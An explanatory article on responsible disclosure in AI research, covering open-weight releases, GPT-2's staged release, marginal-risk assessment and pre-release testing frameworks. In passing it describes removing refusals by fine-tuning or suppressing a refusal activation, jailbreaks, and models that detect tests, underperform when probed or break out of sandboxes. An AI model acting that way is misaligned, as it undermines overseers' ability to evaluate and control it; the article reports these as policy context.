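# Responsible disclosure in AI research: publishing model weights, safety evaluations and interpretability findings

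## What AI researchers can publish and how widely they can share it

Responsible disclosure in AI research means deciding how much to make public about an AI system or a research finding, when, and to whom. The decision falls mostly to the companies that develop AI models, the academic and independent researchers who study them, and the conferences and journals that publish the work. AI researchers have traditionally favored openness. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2019) described a norm that early leaders of machine learning consciously created, under which researchers share their advances so that others can check them and the field can progress. That norm came under strain as models improved, because a system that corrects grammar or translates a letter can also write phishing emails, and releasing it makes both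 uses available.

### Weights, activations and interpretability

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they are learned in training rather than written by hand. Training starts with random weights, has the model predict the next word over a huge body of text, and repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

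A trained model's weights are stored in ordinary, though very large, computer files. Anyone who has the files can run the model without asking permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, while someone else might fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it no longer refuses such requests.

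Activations are the intermediate results a model computes while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change with each input. Interpretability is research into how a model computes its outputs, and much of it consists of recording activations over many inputs and looking for patterns that match something a person could name, such as a topic or a language. Researchers then alter these patterns to test what they do. For example, if a pattern appears whenever a model is about to decline a request, and suppressing it makes the model comply, researchers have good evidence that the pattern plays a part in refusing. They also have a way to switch refusals off. These experiments need white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers.

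Developers have a practical reason to want such methods. Anthropic found that the outputs of its November 2026 Claude release included suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which made good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company supplements its tests with interpretability research and other evidence.

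### What there is to disclose

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorts the parts of an AI system into the model itself, the components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and the components that help them rebuild it. Solaiman acknowledged that these groups overlap, since training data can help with both analysis and rebuilding. Flaws and interpretability findings are knowledge about a model rather than parts of it, but researchers must also decide whether to publish them and how widely to share them.

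Published weights matter most to people who could never afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model. They can adapt the model to a neglected language, or run it on their own machines so that sensitive data stays there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which over 100 experts contributed, weighs these benefits against two kinds of misuse. Malicious users can remove a model's safeguards, and they can study an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the files still has them.

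Training code and data let other researchers reproduce a result and trace a bias or error to its source, but they also help someone train a new model without safeguards. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies, academics and civil-society groups, pointed out that code for training on a single graphics chip has much less potential for misuse than code that scales easily to hundreds.

Architecture and training details (the network's structure, training settings and computing power) help competitors as much as they help scientists and auditors. Developers have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold these details, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason motivated a decision.

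Evaluation results, which cover a model's abilities and its dangerous behaviour, help customers, regulators and other laboratories judge the model, but they can also attract people who would misuse it. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. That result would interest both companies trying to secure their code and criminals trying to break into it.

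A public report of a flaw, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse), helps the developer who can fix it and other developers whose models share it. It also helps attackers until the flaw is fixed. For open-weight models that may take a long time, because the developer cannot make everyone who has a copy install an update.

Interpretability findings can help people check whether a model is safe, but they could also be misused, for example by someone who wants to turn off its safeguards. A better understanding of how models work may also help developers build more powerful ones, an unintended effect that researchers call a capability externality.

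### From fully closed to fully open

A developer who decides to release something still has to choose how widely to share it. Solaiman, by then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, arranged the options as a gradient of six levels and placed each system by how it was first released.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement and selected samples | Gopher (DeepMind) |
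| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, with time between them to look for harm | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | A website or app that runs on the developer's servers | Midjourney (Midjourney) |
| Cloud or API | A programming interface through which other software can send requests, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components such as training data | OPT-175B (Meta) |
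| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) |

More open release makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, but harder for its developer to control misuse. More closed release concentrates power in the few organisations rich enough to build such systems. Staged release is hard to place on this scale because it is more a timetable than a level of access, and GPT-2's staged release ended with the model available to download. Developers can also lose control of the timetable. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

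At the middle levels, a developer can open a hosted model to everybody or only to people it has vetted. Anthropic did both with one underlying model in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is broadly available, with filters that block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research. Organisations must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards in those fields. This is a form of structured access, in which chosen people use or study a model under set conditions while the developer keeps the weights.

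The bottom two rows of the table separate open-weight models from open-source ones, which are often confused. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. To meet the definition of open source set by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, a developer must also release the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may keep the data private where the law prevents sharing it, as with medical records. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and xAI's Grok failed, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. BLOOM, Solaiman's example of full openness, would probably have passed with a different licence. The *International AI Safety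 Report 2026* likewise places BLOOM one step below fully open because its licence restricts use.

Fully open models remain rarer than open-weight ones, but some are recent and large. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon, six models with up to 375 billion parameters (roughly, weights), along with their training data, code and intermediate versions, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five much smaller fully open models on 30 November, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, meant to let researchers with modest computers study how language models learn.

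### Reporting a flaw and publishing a capability

The phrase "responsible disclosure" covers two questions that people often confuse. The first is when to make a flaw public. In computer security, the working answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw, then publishes after it is fixed or a deadline passes. Both sides generally expect the details to become public, and they argue about timing.

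The other question, which researchers call one of publication norms, is whether to publish a capability or an insight at all. The security model offers little help here. The Partnership on AI gave the example of a researcher who discovers how to make realistic fake video. The researcher has no vendor to notify, because the weakness is in human eyesight, which no company can patch. The researcher could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but would have to vet them, and might not find the right ones without announcing the discovery that seemed dangerous. That leaves partial measures. The researcher can delay publication until defences exist or a rival is about to publish anyway, share the work with a few vetted people, or describe the result but withhold the model that produced it.

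### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI tried several of these measures at once in 2019, and the debate over publication norms for AI models largely began there. On 14 February, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The language model had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 8 million web pages, and could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. The company worried that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It therefore published a technical paper and a model less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", although there was no flaw to fix. It expected that others could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many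 did so at first and allow time for discussion.

MIT Technology Review reported split reactions among researchers, with some seeing a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was among the critics. Some commentators proposed renaming the company "ClosedAI".

OpenAI announced the staged release in May 2019; it had not been the original plan. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the stages: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (Early announcements gave slightly lower counts for the smaller models.) The full model came out on 5 November, the date of Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Between releases, four universities and institutes studied the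 models under agreements that took a long time to negotiate, and OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse.

Not all of their findings supported release. In Cornell University's partner study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better.

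However, OpenAI saw people discuss misuse but found no strong evidence of anyone carrying it out. The last increase in model size also seemed to change little. OpenAI reported that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version already in circulation. This reasoning relies on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and public knowledge already allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a known weakness of this approach, which is that small additions can compound. The rise in credibility from the 355-million-parameter version, which scored 6.07, to the full model was more than four times the rise from the 774-million-parameter version.

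The available evidence is not enough to tell whether the delay did any good. The caution may have worked, there may have been little misuse to prevent, or misuse may have gone unseen. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not monitor states or sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The delay was also short. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and a group at Brown University published a similar one partly to show that it could. The effect on other researchers is easier to see. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2 and planned to release his version, decided not to in order to help establish a norm. The makers of GROVER, a comparable model, also held back their largest versions.

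### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

One company improvised the release of GPT-2, and the Partnership on AI spent two years of meetings looking for a more general approach. The resulting report, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), makes six recommendations, two each for individual researchers, heads of research teams, and conferences and journals. Researchers should also report in their papers what the work contributes and why, what might follow from it, and how much computing power it took, which indicates what an attacker would need to copy the result. They should make it normal to discuss the consequences of their work. Heads of research teams should review possible consequences early, while a project can still change course, and should commend people who point out harms. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers check whether authors have engaged seriously with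 consequences, and should set up a separate process for papers that may be too risky to publish.

Keeping those last two separate matters because it lets an ordinary reviewer judge the quality of the discussion, as they would a literature survey, without having to decide whether the paper should be published. The expected effort also depends on the size of the contribution, so a small improvement may need only a sentence and a citation. But the recommendations are voluntary, and a conference has no authority over a company that posts weights on a website or results on a blog. The Partnership itself warned that its proposals could create a false sense of security and curtail open inquiry.

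### Where the positions divide

There are three main positions on what to publish. The first is to publish by default, which supporters say spreads both the benefits and the ability to find faults. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia signed an open letter in July 2026 asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The second position accepts open weights in principle but wants developers to test for dangerous abilities first, because a release is irreversible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the letter by broadly supporting open models and warning about cyber and biological attacks. The third, known as differential publishing, is to weigh the likely benefit and harm of each finding and share some only within trusted groups, including findings that involve no weights. Much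 of the disagreement is about evidence: what physics, cryptography and biology gained or lost by withholding research, whether the rules for software bugs suit flaws in AI, how much open weights add to what attackers can already do, and whom interpretability papers have helped so far. The rest is about power, especially who controls what the public learns from a company's safety tests, and how commercial secrecy harms academic researchers when companies present it as caution.

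## The case for publishing by default

Supporters of publishing by default believe AI researchers should release what they make and learn unless someone can show that a particular release would do serious harm. Most accept that people will misuse some of it. They think secrecy does more damage, because it hides flaws from people who could find them and leaves a powerful technology with the few companies rich enough to build it.

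### The July 2026 letter

The main current statement of this view is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Nvidia's copy lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. At the time, the Trump administration was considering a ban on some Chinese open models, according to Forlini (2026) in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which was free to download and rivalled the best American models. Two days before the letter, more than 200 startups had sent their own appeal against a ban, The Indian Express reported in *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

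The signatories want AI to develop like open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that open weights let a university or a small business build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. Customers also keep control of their data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. On safety, they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many people can examine an open one. They concede that developers cannot control weights once released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but say that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights".

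The letter asks policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, and calls for targeted laws against unlawful copying instead of broad limits on the technique. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called that passage the only surprising part of the letter.

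Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, although both sell mostly closed models. Willison put the total at 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft's later copy lists about 270, including Amazon, SpaceX and the interpretability company Goodfire. Many signatories stand to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it profits when more people run models. Replit builds products on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Forlini suggested that OpenAI may not want the government deciding which models companies can offer.

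Anthropic, which did not sign, sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the opposing position. Commercial motives therefore don't settle who is right, though they are a reason to check the arguments regardless of who makes them. Signing also required little of companies, since the letter doesn't commit them to publish anything.

### Finding errors and repeating results

The argument that outside scrutiny helps find flaws is much older than AI. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals its design. Security researchers came to use "security by obscurity" to criticize systems that depend on nobody knowing how they work. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" (2025)* applies their experience to AI and grants that hiding a design makes an attacker's job somewhat harder. Relying on secrecy is the problem,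 because flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and secrecy keeps away outsiders who might have reported them.

One of the paper's examples is anonymised data. Companies and governments used to remove names from sensitive records and publish the rest, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Some experts had doubts, but little changed until researchers published attacks that identified individuals in data from Netflix, AOL and population registers. Organisations then became more careful, and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning about how much a dataset reveals about any one person.

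The case for publishing by default allows for the delay in coordinated disclosure, but it also depends on people examining what is published. The security expert Bruce Schneier has noted that open-source code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws found. That condition is harder to meet with model weights, because programmers cannot read billions of numbers the way they read lines of code.

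Outsiders have found important flaws by working on open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists research that depended on open weights, including a 2023 study in which Zou and colleagues developed attacks on open models that also worked on closed ones. The developers of the closed models could learn about a weakness from people who had never seen their weights, but so could attackers.

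Open weights also let researchers repeat each other's experiments. A downloaded copy stays the same, but developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, and outsiders can then no longer rerun studies that used them. Some research also needs a model without filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite a group that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech, which most closed models would suppress.

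Researchers need the training data as well as the weights for some of this, for instance to check whether a model had already seen the questions in a test. Reproducibility is therefore a stronger argument for fully open models than for the open-weight models defended in the letter.

### Tools for defenders and the limits of secrecy

The letter's signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Access to a closed model may not be enough, because its developer decides which requests to block, and a request to explain malicious code can look much like a request to write it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of an attack in July 2026, closed models refused, so the company used open ones, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). That month Nvidia and more than 25 other companies founded the Open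 Secure AI Alliance, which calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that broad access could just as easily help attackers. A closed developer can also partly answer the objection by giving vetted defenders a model with looser filters, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.2. That helps organisations that have already been approved, but not one that discovers during an attack that its usual model refuses its requests.

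Supporters of openness also doubt that withholding a model keeps it from a determined adversary for long. Meta tried to limit its LLaMA model to researchers in 2023, but the weights quickly leaked. Even without leaks, competitors catch up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimated that publicly available abilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. If secrecy gains so little time, they argued, the urgent task is to make society more resilient to attacks. Defenders could still make good use of a few months, so this is a better argument against relying on secrecy than against ever delaying a release.

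The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made a similar case in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. The EFF considered the comparison with software flaws useless because no vendor could fix the public's tendency to believe convincing fake text. Without a patch to wait for, there was no date after which publication would become safe. The EFF thought delay would make matters worse, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model while everyone else had less chance to study it and prepare.

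The EFF also complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists, while independent researchers got a list of possible risks with no detailed assessment. It asked OpenAI to give academics full access. More broadly, it worried that if a respected laboratory abandoned the expectation that researchers share their work, others might follow. That expectation counteracts the commercial reasons companies already have to keep data and code private.

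The staged release that followed answered some of these complaints, but the worry about precedent proved more justified. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through a programming interface, and the leading American laboratories now keep their strongest models closed.

### Who controls the technology

Much of the case for openness concerns power and would stand even if closed models were perfectly secure. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will do for everyone who uses it. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that people who have the weights can set different rules, and that a greater variety of models limits the damage from any one fault. They compared dependence on a few models with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws of 2018, which affected a huge number of computers because so many used similar processors. The letter's signatories also warn of "single points of failure".

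Publishing weights can also lower prices, because any company with enough servers can then offer the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models make it harder for officials to interfere with people's access to information.

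These benefits have limits. Kapoor and colleagues expected open models to do little about concentration in the market for specialised chips, where Nvidia makes its money. They also found the economic benefits largely undocumented. Some who want more open models would still not release them by default. The Manhattan Institute, for example, proposes releasing American weights regularly, but only after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

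### Measuring marginal risk

An AI model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus is less alarming if a web search returns the same information. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) called an MIT study a cautionary tale about judging the risks of open models without such a comparison. Kapoor and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to estimate marginal risk, the danger that a release adds. They based their six-step framework on threat modelling in computer security. Spear phishing, in which a scammer sends emails tailored to each victim, shows how the framework works.

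1. The analyst describes the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here it might be a scammer with few technical skills who plans a campaign and has a model write the emails.
2. The analyst estimates the risk that exists without open models. Scammers already write tailored emails by hand, so the analyst needs to know how often these succeed and how much harm they do.
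3. Next come existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter out many phishing attempts, whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. Cheaper emails matter if more of them get past the filters and fool more people. The comparison should include closed models, since scammers may be able to get around their safeguards too.
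5. Defences can improve, so the analyst considers how easily people could counter any added risk. An email provider might, for instance, use AI to build a better filter.
6. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. A finding of low risk might depend on filters keeping up with better models, or on the writing having been cheap already.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess Hazell's *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2023). They found that Hazell clearly identified the threat and partly covered the existing risk and possible new defences. But the study had little on how well current protections work, nothing on whether open models could get past them, and no explicit analysis of its assumptions. Showing that a model can write good scam emails is useful, but we can't tell from that how many more people will lose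 money.

The researchers examined seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, though the researchers stressed that this did not make the studies wrong.

The framework doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open image models, which people had fine-tuned to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Older software could produce such images, but the new models made it much easier for people without expertise, and there were already victims. But the researchers judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low. They made that judgement in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically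 change the balance between attack and defence. AI models have since become far better at finding vulnerabilities, so the low estimate needs new evidence.

### The burden of proof

Kapoor and colleagues advised policymakers to consider further intervention once research had reduced uncertainty about a particular misuse and shown a marginal risk large enough to matter. Even then, their example was strengthening the targets of attack rather than withholding the model. Anyone who wants to restrict a release must therefore show that the model adds harm beyond what closed models and existing tools allow, and that defenders could not readily absorb that harm.

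Those who propose a restriction must also justify the burden it places on open developers, who cannot monitor how people use downloaded weights and so may be unable to comply with rules that closed developers can follow. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open systems would favour closed ones at home and let other countries lead in open models.

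However, the framework estimates risk and doesn't assign the burden of proof to either side. A cautious developer could follow the same six steps and keep a model private until the results showed that the added risk was small. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the framework was not a complete guide to release decisions. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The presumption in favour of release comes from the benefits of openness, and people who value those benefits less can reasonably start from the opposite presumption.

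The default matters because good evidence is still scarce. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the added risk of open weights as unclear, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still lack systematic comparisons with existing models and tools. In the United States, the default currently favours release. The Trump administration told developers in summer 2026 that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Exempting these models spares their developers a hurdle but also removes a possible source of the evidence that critics of a release would need.

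### Irreversible releases and slow defences

Publishing by default works best when people can correct their mistakes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block users or withdraw the model if it sees serious misuse. With open weights, developers may not have proof of harm until thousands of people already have copies. The history of anonymised data strongly supports the case for outside scrutiny, but it also illustrates this problem. Organisations learned to be more careful with new datasets, but they could not take back the ones they had published.

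An assessment made at release can also go out of date. Users may fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards or find new ways to use it, and each new model changes the baseline for the next. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, found that the marginal risk of that release was small but recommended also considering absolute risk, because small increases can add up.

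The argument about equipping defenders is most convincing for software, where a company can use the same AI model to find a flaw and help write the patch. The letter takes its examples of defence from cybersecurity and doesn't mention biology. If someone used an open model to help make a dangerous virus, scientists would need time to develop and test a vaccine, and governments would need more time to distribute it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* mentions a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, because its flaws, like those in biosecurity, are hard to fix. Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to assess six things, including ease of defence. Where defence is slow and a release is permanent, their framework gives much less support to publishing first and looking for evidence of harm afterwards.

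## The case for testing models before their weights are released

Supporters of pre-release testing accept most of what open developers say about the benefits of openness. They want each model tested for dangerous capabilities, such as being able to guide a novice through making a virus, before anyone can download it. If the tests find none, they want the weights published. For most models, the result is the same as publishing by default. The two sides disagree about the most capable models. Supporters of testing want evidence that these are safe before they are released, while open developers want evidence of harm before releases are restricted.

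### Why an irreversible release needs an earlier check

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made this case at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had done much more good than harm until then, and thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level where the most extreme risks begin. Their argument was about models they expected soon, which might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

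Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because people spot bugs, developers fix them and users install the fixes. Seger and colleagues expected the opposite for very capable AI models. People who have the weights can remove safeguards, fine-tune the model to add dangerous abilities, and find weaknesses that would be hard to discover from outside. Flaws in a model also take a lot of time and money to find and fix, and a criminal who relies on a flaw has a strong reason to keep the old version.

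The case also depends on there being other ways to get the benefits of openness. Seger and colleagues proposed giving researchers and auditors structured access to check models, organising secure collaborations to speed up useful research, and involving more people in decisions about AI so that a few companies don't control it. They admitted that these substitutes have shortcomings. A researcher with structured access still needs the developer's permission. Having a say in how a company is run does little for a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines.

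Seger and colleagues concluded that some models would be too risky to open "at least initially", but might become safe to publish once defences improved. They wanted risk assessments to cover how people could change a model by fine-tuning it. They also wanted governments to enforce the rules, for example through licences or fines, when the stakes were high enough.

Their forecast has held up best in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities and strictly limited its release, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

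### Amodei's July 2026 statement

Dario Amodei made the best-known recent case for testing in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter in support of open weights. Some people had accused the company of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

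Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. Open weights matter little here, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Amodei also fears that people will use capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they don't behave as their developers intended. Open weights may increase these risks. But a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not help, because people planning such attacks are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses.

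Amodei therefore asked for three other measures. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Governments should also require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before developers release any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, including those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

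Amodei gave biology as an example of a field where broad access may favour attackers. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Amodei wanted testing to settle such questions. Testers can measure how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but testing the model can't show how fast a country could vaccinate its people.

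### Setting a threshold for open weights

A testing rule needs a limit that a model must not cross, and Amodei's statement didn't include one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, is a more detailed attempt. Its authors work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They adapted an earlier framework that often assumed the developer could block users or withdraw a model, and limited the new one to open-weight models near the frontier.

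The process has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results, reducing the risks and governing the whole process. The developer first lists the ways a release could cause harm. Some of these harms are accidental. For example, fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training, and a flaw in a popular model can spread to every product built on it. Concordia AI and Z.AI left out the risk of people losing control of an AI system because they saw no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. Amodei's proposal is broader in this respect because it includes alignment tests.

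The second stage sets "red lines", which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. Developers judge how close a model is to these thresholds along four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the developer assesses | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will run the model, and under what oversight | People can run it anywhere, out of the developer's sight |
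| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets the model at the same time |
| Enabling capability | Which of the model's abilities a harmful plan would depend on | The developer must count what a well-resourced team could add by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society could withstand the harm and recover | Defenders get the model too, and can adapt it |

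The first three rows add up to society's exposure, and the last row, resilience, is how much exposure society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when exposure exceeds resilience.

Open weights need a wider safety margin because a tester has to assume that someone will remove the model's protections. Suppose a closed model and an open one contain the same information about dangerous viruses. The closed model's developer filters requests and bans suspicious accounts, so a tester can reasonably assess it with those protections in place. The tester has to assess the open model as if its protections were gone, so it becomes unacceptable at a lower level of ability.

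The largest open models need expensive hardware and expertise to run and alter, which somewhat limits who can remove their safeguards. But one professional team can remove them and post the altered model for everyone else. The difference between open and closed models is also smaller in practice, because customers have sometimes overridden a closed model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

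Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend an overall judgement, without a formula or a separate pass mark for each dimension, so two careful assessors could reach different answers about the same model. Resilience is especially hard to apply because it varies from country to country, and published weights are available in all of them.

### From test results to a release decision

In the analysis stage, the developer tries to identify the worst that others could do with the weights. Asking a model dangerous questions shows only the minimum it can do, because it may refuse to answer or perform below its ability. Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to also attack their own models by fine-tuning them for harmful tasks and editing their weights, and then to estimate the marginal risk. A model that surpasses the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well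 below them would need only simplified checks.

Even this testing can miss dangers, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and someone may later find a better way to draw out a dangerous ability.

The evaluation stage sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer can publish the weights of a green model if the risk is broadly acceptable even for the altered versions that people are likely to make. The developer suspends the release of a red model. Yellow models are harder to handle because a closed developer can vet users and filter their requests, but these controls are lost once the weights are published. The developer of an open model would instead limit access or release it in stages.

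Z.AI followed this approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing dual-use risks, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

The remaining stages cover what developers can do about the risks they find. Safety training offers weak protection because a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection because users can't reactivate knowledge the model never had, though they can still supply the missing information in a prompt. In modular training, which Amodei also mentioned, developers confine selected abilities to parts of the model that they can leave out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. The final stage, governance, extends responsibility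 to hosting sites and to companies that adapt the model. It remains unsettled who is liable when someone alters a model to do harm.

Other guidance also favours releasing in steps. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary guidance written at the University of California, Berkeley, that builds on the US government's framework for managing AI risks. It asks developers to use baseline controls where appropriate, including independent audits, adversarial testing, and "structured access or staged release". A developer who plans to publish weights can stage the release by first offering the model through an interface and watching how people use it.

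Unlike laboratory tests, a trial of this kind provides evidence from real users while the developer can still withdraw the model. However, the safeguards are on during the trial, so users' behaviour reveals little about what a fine-tuned copy could do. A patient attacker could also wait for the weights. The interface trial and the worst-case tests each cover some of the other's gaps, which is a good reason to do both, as Z.AI did.

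### How law treats open weights

The European Union comes closest to putting this position into law. Its AI Act exempts developers of openly licensed general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but not if the models pose systemic risk, which broadly means they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and keep them secure, whether or not the weights are open. A company that modifies someone else's model, including an open one, can become legally responsible for it if the changes significantly affect its abilities or risks, though this won't deter anonymous criminals.

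In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced AI models before release. At a closed meeting on 4 August, the White House told AI companies that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that American open-weight models are also exempt, although they could face review after a breakthrough in capability. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House decided not to publish the framework, which includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

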